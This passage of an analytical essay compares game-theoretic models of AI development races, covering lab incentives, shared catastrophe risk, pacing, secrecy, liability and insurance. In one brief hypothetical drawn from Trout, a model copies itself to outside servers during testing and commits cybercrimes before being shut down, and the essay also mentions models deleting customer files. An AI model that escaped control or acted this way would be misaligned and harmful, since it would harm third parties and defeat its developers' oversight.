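Adding such a company would take nothing away from the others. The effect of adding competitors can even reverse. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that destroys all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless.

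### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three labs to find out how much of their haste comes from the prize and how much from the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on others.

The race covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. It uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The danger rises with the capability of the models in use and with the speed at which labs train stronger ones, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the baseline, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later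 stage by almost two thirds.

In this model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all. If they survive, each lab is worth a certain amount, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that amount. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time. The labs also discount future income by 0.25% a month.

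For one of three competing labs, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% because the income comes sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. The lab weighs this 2.75% against the extra danger, but it counts only its own loss in a catastrophe, which is a third of what the three labs would lose together. It is therefore willing to speed up until a month saved adds three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the cumulative hazard.

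A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff gives a very different answer. It counts the losses of all three labs, and the prize drops out of the calculation because one of them will win it at any common speed. That leaves only the 0.25%, so slowing down is worthwhile as long as another month removes more hazard than that.

| | Hazard reduction needed to justify another month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
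| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months comes from putting a 3.1% research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

A common rule that stretched the period by more than four years would be hard to sustain. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%. Gan also gives a 4.1% probability of catastrophe under a common rule, but this assumes that labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety. Racing labs that did the same would face a 53.6% probability, rather than 75%.

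The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 5.8% depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the losses acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. The gain it triples is only 0.25% without the contest, but 2.75% with it. Neither force alone comes close to producing a race at 50% research, so quoting the 91% as the contest's share without mentioning the order would be misleading.

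#### Restraint by one lab and other remedies

If one lab slows to the common rule's 0.06% by itself, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction. Most of this smaller reduction comes from the restrained lab, which had been producing a third of the hazard. Removing nearly all of that third would lower the probability to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react.

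UChicago Harris presents a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model with three labs, a small act of restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is less. In the baseline case the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to small acts of restraint. A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

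More spending on safety lowers the risk, but labs use some of the improvement to go faster. When every lab must spend 25% on safety, racing labs put the remaining 75% into capability research. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed. The accord is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits and sets no limit on how fast labs develop.

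Open source does much better, at least in an ideal form in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves all of them forward together, so each weighs the full danger it adds against its own gain from finishing sooner. The labs then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, publication comes with delays, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings. Any of these could bring back part of the race or create a new one.

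The number of labs also matters a great deal. Two racing labs would devote 11% to research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four or five would go as fast as they could and face 81%. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, so the result doesn't come from splitting a fixed pool, but it does depend on how the hazard grows with the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

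#### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes, along with the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes them as a scenario rather than estimates. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs were racing this hard, and how much a common rule would change, but it can't show that real labs are doing so.

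The case for blaming the contest is weaker when the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. In that case, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%.

The calibration fails if the assumed probability of disaster is below about 11.8%, because the labs would then spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize for speed. This is awkward because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the probability of disaster in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. That is fair, but the result still depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger.

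The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that finishing quickly has a safety benefit, because it shortens the exposure. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals spend 50% on research would do better to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. Gan can keep a race going in these cases by leaving the value of a head start at its baseline, but the labs then race at the maximum speed. The calibration fails in the same way if a pause is much less useful for safety, or if models already in use account for more than about 79% of the hazard.

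The most important assumption is that AI becomes safer with time. In the baseline, half of the safety learning happens as time passes, without dedicated computing power. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Deploying at an expected loss

A lab in Gan's model can at least make itself safer by slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, removes even that incentive. Two equally placed states are developing AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are:

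Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear in the value of V at which the leader expects to break even:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in that range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first.

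Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 200 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader breaks even only at 62.5. If V is 30, the leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −40, so both want to lead. Doubling D to 400 raises the break-even point to 112.5 but leaves the threshold for wanting to lead at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without making either rival more cautious.

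A state's trust in its own methods makes this worse. If it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10. In the example, this cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather lead even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. It might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, which would strengthen each state's reason to deploy before a rival it considers careless.

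#### Sharing the prize

Tan's main remedy is to give the second state part of the prize. The share needed to close the suicide region is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the numbers above, S* is 40/90, or about 44%. It would be 22% if D were 20 and 49% if D were 2,000. The required share approaches one half as the possible catastrophe gets worse, and with an equal split neither state gains by going first. At S*, the states also wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together.

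Making the leader liable for an unsafe system works too, but the liability would have to be twice D. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up collateral for a global catastrophe. Smaller amounts would still raise the threshold for deployment, and the rule is more practical for disasters that courts and companies would survive.

Tan assumes that the winner would dominate its rival in every field, including the military. A state that powerful could refuse to share nearly half the prize, and the loser could not force it to. An agreement to share would therefore need enforcement that still worked after the race was over.

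The size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out because Tan compares leading now with following now, as if the rival would otherwise deploy immediately and with the same chance of safety, π. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy next month, and that another month of safety research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.85. If V is 20, deploying now yields an expected −34, while waiting and losing the race yields −30. Waiting is better, even though V is well above Tan's threshold of 12.5. If D is 400, the advantage of waiting grows from 4 to 14, so the size of the catastrophe matters again when a short delay makes the outcome safer.

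### What the winner gets

In all four models, rivals accept more danger than they would choose together, and a catastrophe hurts the losers as well as the winner. They differ more over the prize:

| Model | What the winner gains over a loser | Who wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | e, the team's dislike of a rival's success | The highest score, for certain |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A very large benefit from reaching AGI first | More speed improves the odds |
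| Gan | A prize worth half of the industry's final value | An early arrival improves the odds |
| Tan | Nearly all the value of AGI | The first to deploy, for certain |

None of these prizes was measured, which is a serious limitation because the models' results depend heavily on the size of the prize and the advantage of being early. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take every precaution if enmity is zero. In Gan's model, if a head start matters half as much, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. In Tan's model, states lose their reason to hurry when they split the prize equally.

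The models also differ on whether a rival can reduce the danger by holding back. In Gan's model, a lab can do so because its own research adds to the hazard, and labs slow down more when slowing down prevents more harm. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, someone else will deploy the same risky system at once, so the danger remains. Which model is more realistic probably depends on how close the rivals are and how quickly they could replace one another.

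The rivals in these models do not adjust their speed to one another during the race, apart from the occasional binding promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust at every moment and finds that mutual pacing can then be stable if the danger is high enough.

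## The view that shared danger can restrain rivals

If a disaster would ruin the winner of a race along with everyone else, rushing to win may be a bad bet even for a selfish rival. The AI race would then be a Stag Hunt, and rivals who trusted each other would not need anyone to enforce restraint. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also calls AI competition a Stag Hunt, but because countries can get more out of AI by working together, which the argument from danger does not require.

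*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who disagree with this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and tempting. Hunter Ash argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb without firing it, and so always has something to retaliate with. But people who fear AI believe that building the system is equivalent to firing the bomb, which would leave a country that keeps its promise unable to retaliate against one that cheats. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

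### When building alone stops paying

The post answers with a simple model in which A and B each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. Whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability q, which costs each side D. Otherwise the builder gains W at the other side's expense. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first, so the hope of winning and the fear of losing cancel out and only the danger is left. A's payoffs are:

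| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| A builds | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If B builds, A does better to build too. If B holds back, building brings A less than nothing when

q > W / (W + D)

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below that probability and a Stag Hunt above it. The boundary is 10% if D is nine times W and 1% if D is 99 times W. Ash's 50% is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

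Crossing the boundary makes cooperation possible, but it may still take a great deal of trust. With these payoffs, the trust threshold works out at (1 − q)W / (qD). If W is 1 and D is 9:

| Probability of catastrophe | Payoff from building alone | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.50 | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 11% | −0.10 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 11% |

The post is right that the pain of losing to a rival does not affect the boundary, but that pain does raise the trust threshold. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, a 20% danger still makes the game a Stag Hunt, but the threshold rises from 44% to 71%. Aschenbrenner's worry about being permanently left behind is therefore still a reason for distrust.

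### Testing the assumptions

The model uses the same q whether or not there is a race, but if B holds back, A can take its time. Suppose that racing carries a 20% danger and that an unhurried builder could reduce it to 5%. With W at 1 and D at 9, building alone is then worth 0.50 to A, so trusting B to hold back gives A a reason to build. The game is now Chicken rather than a Stag Hunt, because A loses 1.40 if B builds alone but would lose 1.80 by joining the race. The argument therefore holds only if the danger remains large even for a careful builder with no competition, which is a stronger claim than that haste is dangerous.

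The post also assumes that only the first system matters, which may make restraint look harder than it is. Its author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster and the danger is high enough, holding back might be best whatever the rival does.

The ratio of D to W depends on the person. A leader who expects AI to cure ageing within their own lifetime, or to bring them unmatched power, may value winning as much as they fear catastrophe, which puts the boundary at 50%. For someone who values winning nine times as much as they fear catastrophe, it is 90%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If D is nine times W, 10% is on the boundary, where even complete trust leaves a builder indifferent. If D is 99 times W, the same 10% gives a trust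 threshold of only 9%.

A race can also start when only one rival doubts the danger. If A puts the danger at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will build regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it will build too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* allows for more outcomes than these two games. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes the risk. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and technological uncertainty is fairly low, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a Stag Hunt, and above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because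 racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, has a similar result. According to Tan's summary, it finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks this applies only before a race has begun. When the rival is already accelerating, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects the decision, as in Tan's own model in the previous section.

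Yet a rival that is already racing might slow down if it saw a reason to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The strength of this effect depends on what each side can see and how quickly it can respond, which a one-shot payoff table leaves out.

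### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a pause to top speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in institutions, advances at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any time, even during a pause, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and both gain if they advance together.

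Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm races to catch up if it is behind. If it is ahead, it may race a little further but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Two pacing firms that are level at the threshold move forward as the threshold does.

The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with the growth that the firms give up by going slowly. Suppose a firm's own racing raises its profit by 60% a year, its rival's racing lowers it by 40%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both race, profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace, they grow by 10% without any danger. Pacing therefore costs them 10 points of growth, and it is worth that only if racing would expose them to a hazard of at least 10% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half the growth from its own work, or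 30 points. Above a 30% hazard, a leader gains by slowing for a while even then. With a constant hazard above the threshold, this gives three regions:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | What is stable |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 10% to 30% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the safety threshold considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival is a racer, slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

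Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. Suppose instead that the contest becomes fiercer, so that a firm's own racing now raises its profit by 90% a year and its rival's racing lowers it by 70%. Pacing still becomes possible at a 10% hazard, because the firms gain no more from racing together than before. But racing now remains stable up to a 45% hazard. In this model, a winner-takes-all market doesn't prevent restraint, but it lets a race continue at levels of danger that would otherwise have ended it.

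Firms that start far above the threshold keep racing even if both follow the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. This is a reason to start pacing early. Restraint is also harder in practice than in the model, where both firms know exactly where the threshold is. If real companies disagreed about how much safety research had achieved, one company's pacing could look like racing to the other. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to others would find pacing easier.

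#### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has been able to see exactly how capable its rival is, but real companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a new model earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the other firm. A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret. By the time its rival notices, the secret racer has a lead it can keep, since both then race at the same speed.

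Below the lower hazard boundary, pacing is impossible whatever the lag. When the hazard is above the upper boundary, pacing can survive a lag of any length. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and the formulas show how short. In the example with growth effects of 60% and 40%, if the firms also discount future profits by 25% a year, these are the longest lags that pacing can survive:

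| Hazard | Ordinary contest (60% and 40%) | Fiercer contest (90% and 70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% a year | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20% a year | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |

It takes less secrecy to undermine restraint when the danger is modest or the contest is fierce. The exact figures depend on the made-up growth rates, but the direction is to be expected, because a secret lead is worth more in a fiercer contest and greater danger makes exploiting that lead less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as the evaluation group METR, in each company. Even a very short lag before rivals see each other's progress does not guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium.

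### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot resume development once they stop. The danger comes from developing more advanced systems, not from having them, so it ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard reaches the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

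Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. The hazard starts at 10% a year and grows by a continuous 40% a year. With perfect observation, both firms stop after about four years, when the hazard reaches 50% and the cumulative chance of disaster is 63%. If they could sign a binding agreement on a common stopping date, they would choose to stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard is 25% and the cumulative chance of disaster is 31%.

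When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each may lose too much by stopping first, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. When they learn faster, each firm would still like the other to stop first, so both may go somewhat past the stopping point while they wait. This overshoot shrinks as firms learn of a stop sooner.

#### Trust and the speed of news

Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a firm that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust here means the probability that a rival is not such a firm. In their main example the technology is so dangerous that two firms which fully trusted each other would want to stop immediately. The hazard is 100% a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. (The model has no fixed unit of time, and a year is used here for illustration.)

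There are three zones of trust. With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, it pays to stop first, and two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever. The boundaries between the zones move with the speed of news:

| Average wait for news of a stop | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
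| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 13 months | Below 12% | None | Above 12% |
| 6 months | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |

As news gets faster, the smallest amount of trust that makes stopping possible rises from 7% to 12% and then falls again. This happens because the firms can either both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With faster news, a firm loses less by breaking an agreed date and waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which makes it harder for them to stop together. But the rival can also respond sooner to a firm that stops first, so once news is fast enough, going first becomes worthwhile.

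For example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than 28 months on average, they may be able to stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping becomes possible again. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, and it may be better to improve monitoring a lot or leave it alone.

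These trust levels are low only because the danger is so extreme. If the hazard were 60% a year instead of 100%, firms that waited two years for news would need about 38% trust instead of 9%.

#### Danger that remains after stopping

More danger favours restraint in these examples, but not in every version of the model. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. Stopping then prevents only the increase in danger. If λ is the current hazard, λ′ the speed at which it is rising and r the discount rate, a firm stops when the growth in its profits from pressing on is no more than

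λ′ / (r + λ)

Suppose r is 10% and the hazard is rising by 10 percentage points a year. At a current hazard of 10%, the expression equals 50%, so a firm that could raise its profits by 30% stops. At a current hazard of 40%, the expression falls to 20% and the same firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that may soon lose everything anyway has less to protect.

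People may react the same way. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a higher risk of extinction makes individuals more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it. Since impatience also makes pacing harder, a leader who thinks the world is already in great danger could be less inclined to slow down.

### The case between states

The argument that shared danger can restrain rivals is in some ways stronger for governments, because they have to worry about war as well as accidents. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. The first is that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states care above all about survival. They try to show that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

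A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which would also make the system harder to control. A state that raced would face a serious risk of attack unless its rivals had not noticed how important the technology was, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. If they had not noticed the technology's importance, there would be no race to win. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because the data centres would be hard to hide. If the rivals expected to win, the race would be close and leave no time for caution.

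Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting Stag Hunt with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, each side does better by cooperating if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above 1/9, or about 11%. This low trust threshold supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

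In another of their examples, cooperation requires much more trust. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would do the same. The added risks of war and of tyranny at home are meant to reduce the trust required. If they raised the danger of building from 10% to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure. The case for easy cooperation therefore depends on how likely those risks are, which Katzke and Futerman don't estimate.

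Transparency can also harm states. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and no part of the economy would depend on superintelligence yet. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

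Leaders may not share this view of the danger. Someone can believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that American engineers would keep control of it, and the argument doesn't show that these beliefs are inconsistent. Leaders' interests may also differ from those of their countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* lists this among its limitations and gives the example of an American president who has to think about elections every four years. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from different payoffs, in which cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth but each does better by sabotaging the other. Game theory cannot settle which payoffs are right.

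### What leaders believe about the danger

The disagreement depends on whether decision-makers think the danger is large and whether they think it would hit them even if they won. Dasdan likewise says his own argument for restraint holds only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-takes-all prize, and if decision-makers take that into account.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that concern is growing. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that officials take the subject seriously, but weak evidence that they would give up an advantage. Governments give up little by signing a declaration, and the heads of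 leading AI companies kept building AI after signing a statement about the risk of extinction that same year. Those company heads' support for pacing in September 2026 is weak evidence for the same reason.

Conduct would be more informative. A company that let outsiders see its unreleased models would give up the chance to race in secret, which is a sacrifice only if it might have wanted to do so. Its reaction to a serious but non-catastrophic accident would also be informative. Fudenberg and Koh's models mostly predict that rivals who come to see the technology as more dangerous will slow down, while Tan predicts that such a warning will not stop them.

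The most informative test would be how a developer responds when it learns from a source it trusts that its closest rival has slowed down. It should slow down too if the two are in a Stag Hunt, but use the time to get ahead if they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

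## The view that competition protects the public

A frontier AI developer whose model deletes a customer's files may soon lose that customer to a rival. A monopolist would lose much less, because its customers would have no alternative. Many people therefore think that rivalry makes AI safer, and that a single dominant AI company would be more dangerous than several companies racing each other. Some also doubt that one company will capture the whole market, since rivals have so far caught up with the leader within months.

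### How rivalry can make products safer

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm gets 4 by shipping while its rival tests and 0 by testing while its rival ships. Suppose customers can see which product is safer, and enough of them switch to move 2 units of profit from the careless firm to the careful one. If Firm B tests, Firm A now gets 3 by testing and 2 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 2 by testing and 1 by shipping. Testing is better either way, so neither firm needs to trust the other. Any transfer above 1 unit has this effect.

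Anthropic's leaders use "race to the top" to describe the hope that one company's safety practices will push the others to match them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models were, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. That fits the theory, but governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time, and a published policy is easier to copy than the care behind it.

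Economists have studied the same mechanism in other industries. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews models in which companies with very similar products spend too much on safety, because each improvement takes customers from a rival. When customers see the products as poor substitutes, each company behaves more like a monopolist and saves money by taking less care. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

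Late movers can also learn from the leader's mistakes. A company that launches six months after the leader can see which features failed and which complaints ended up in court, and fix those faults before its own release. This works only for faults that show up quickly and become public.

Reputation can help when customers can't judge a product, but Trout cites research finding that it becomes less effective as competition increases. More rivals may therefore give customers more choice but make a good reputation less valuable to each company.

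### Which harms the market prices

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt a company's own customers or third parties, and whether they are small and frequent or rare and very costly (losses above $100 million). The market deals best with small, frequent harm to customers. For example, chatbots that invent facts have mostly caused minor accidents, such as telling customers about company policies that don't exist, but their unreliability also discourages banks from using them for important work. A developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business, so developers have a strong reason to try even if no regulator asks them to.

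Customers have much less reason to pay for other people's protection than for their own. Trout imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer. A rival that had spent heavily to prevent such an escape could show its customers only that none had occurred.

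Rare disasters are hard for the market to price, even when customers would be the victims. Suppose one company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a more careful rival has a 0.1% chance. The chance that neither causes one in five years is about 95%, so their records will probably look the same even though one company is ten times as dangerous.

| Source of pressure | Frequent harm to customers | Harm to third parties | Rare catastrophe |
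| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' choices | Strong if they can compare products | Weak | Weak |
| Reputation | Often strong | Depends on publicity | Weak until one happens |
| Learning from the leader | Useful | Useful if the harm is public | Too late |
| Liability | Adds to market pressure | Often the main incentive | Limited by what a company can pay |
| Insurance | Adds little | Useful if insurers check conduct | Could help most, but policies usually exclude it |

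Liability provides some of the protection that competition doesn't, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a company with $20 billion could cause $200 billion of damage, a precaution that lowers the probability of that damage by one percentage point saves society an expected $2 billion but saves the company only $200 million.

Trout was surprised to conclude that this is probably not the main problem in AI. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, although many start-ups could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case in 2025, but it has since sold shares to the public, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its annualised revenue above $65 billion. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently even if the law made their companies keep $80 billion in cash.

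Trout sees more serious problems in the race for market share, in founders' overconfidence and in the economics of safety research. Competition can make the research problem worse. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and is worth $1 per customer to a company that uses the results. A company with 200 million customers would gain $200 million, so it would pay for the project. If four companies had 50 million customers each, each would gain only $50 million, and none would pay for it alone. They would have even less reason to pay if rivals could copy the results for free. A disaster at one company could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as happened to nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, but each company considers only its own share of that loss.

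Fierce price competition may also make companies less careful. Trout cites research, including a study of airlines, which finds that businesses with thin profit margins have less safe products or more injuries at work. One explanation is that a company has reason to spend less on precautions if poor sales are more likely to bankrupt it than lawsuits are. The evidence on pollution is less clear. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

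#### What insurers could add

An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has reason to prevent it. It can inspect companies' work, charge careful ones less or refuse to cover careless ones. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

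Higher premiums alone would not stop a race. If a developer's premium equals the expected cost of its accidents, it faces much the same trade-off between speed and safety as it did without insurance. According to Trout, insurers make more difference when they fund safety research or insist on minimum precautions. They can do this partly because they don't care which customer wins.

For AI, Trout recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would all use one specialised insurer that they owned jointly, but Trout thinks this is unlikely without government intervention. Insurance could be a good way to reduce catastrophic risk, but the best version of it depends on a legal requirement and a monopoly insurer, so it gives little support to leaving safety to competition.

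### Have rivals kept up?

People often treat three claims as one: that a single firm will win, that firms believe a single firm will win, and that the market rewards speed. Any of them could be true without the others. Recent evidence on how fast rivals catch up mainly concerns the first claim.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on a progress index, while the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.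 The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag has not changed in a consistent direction:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

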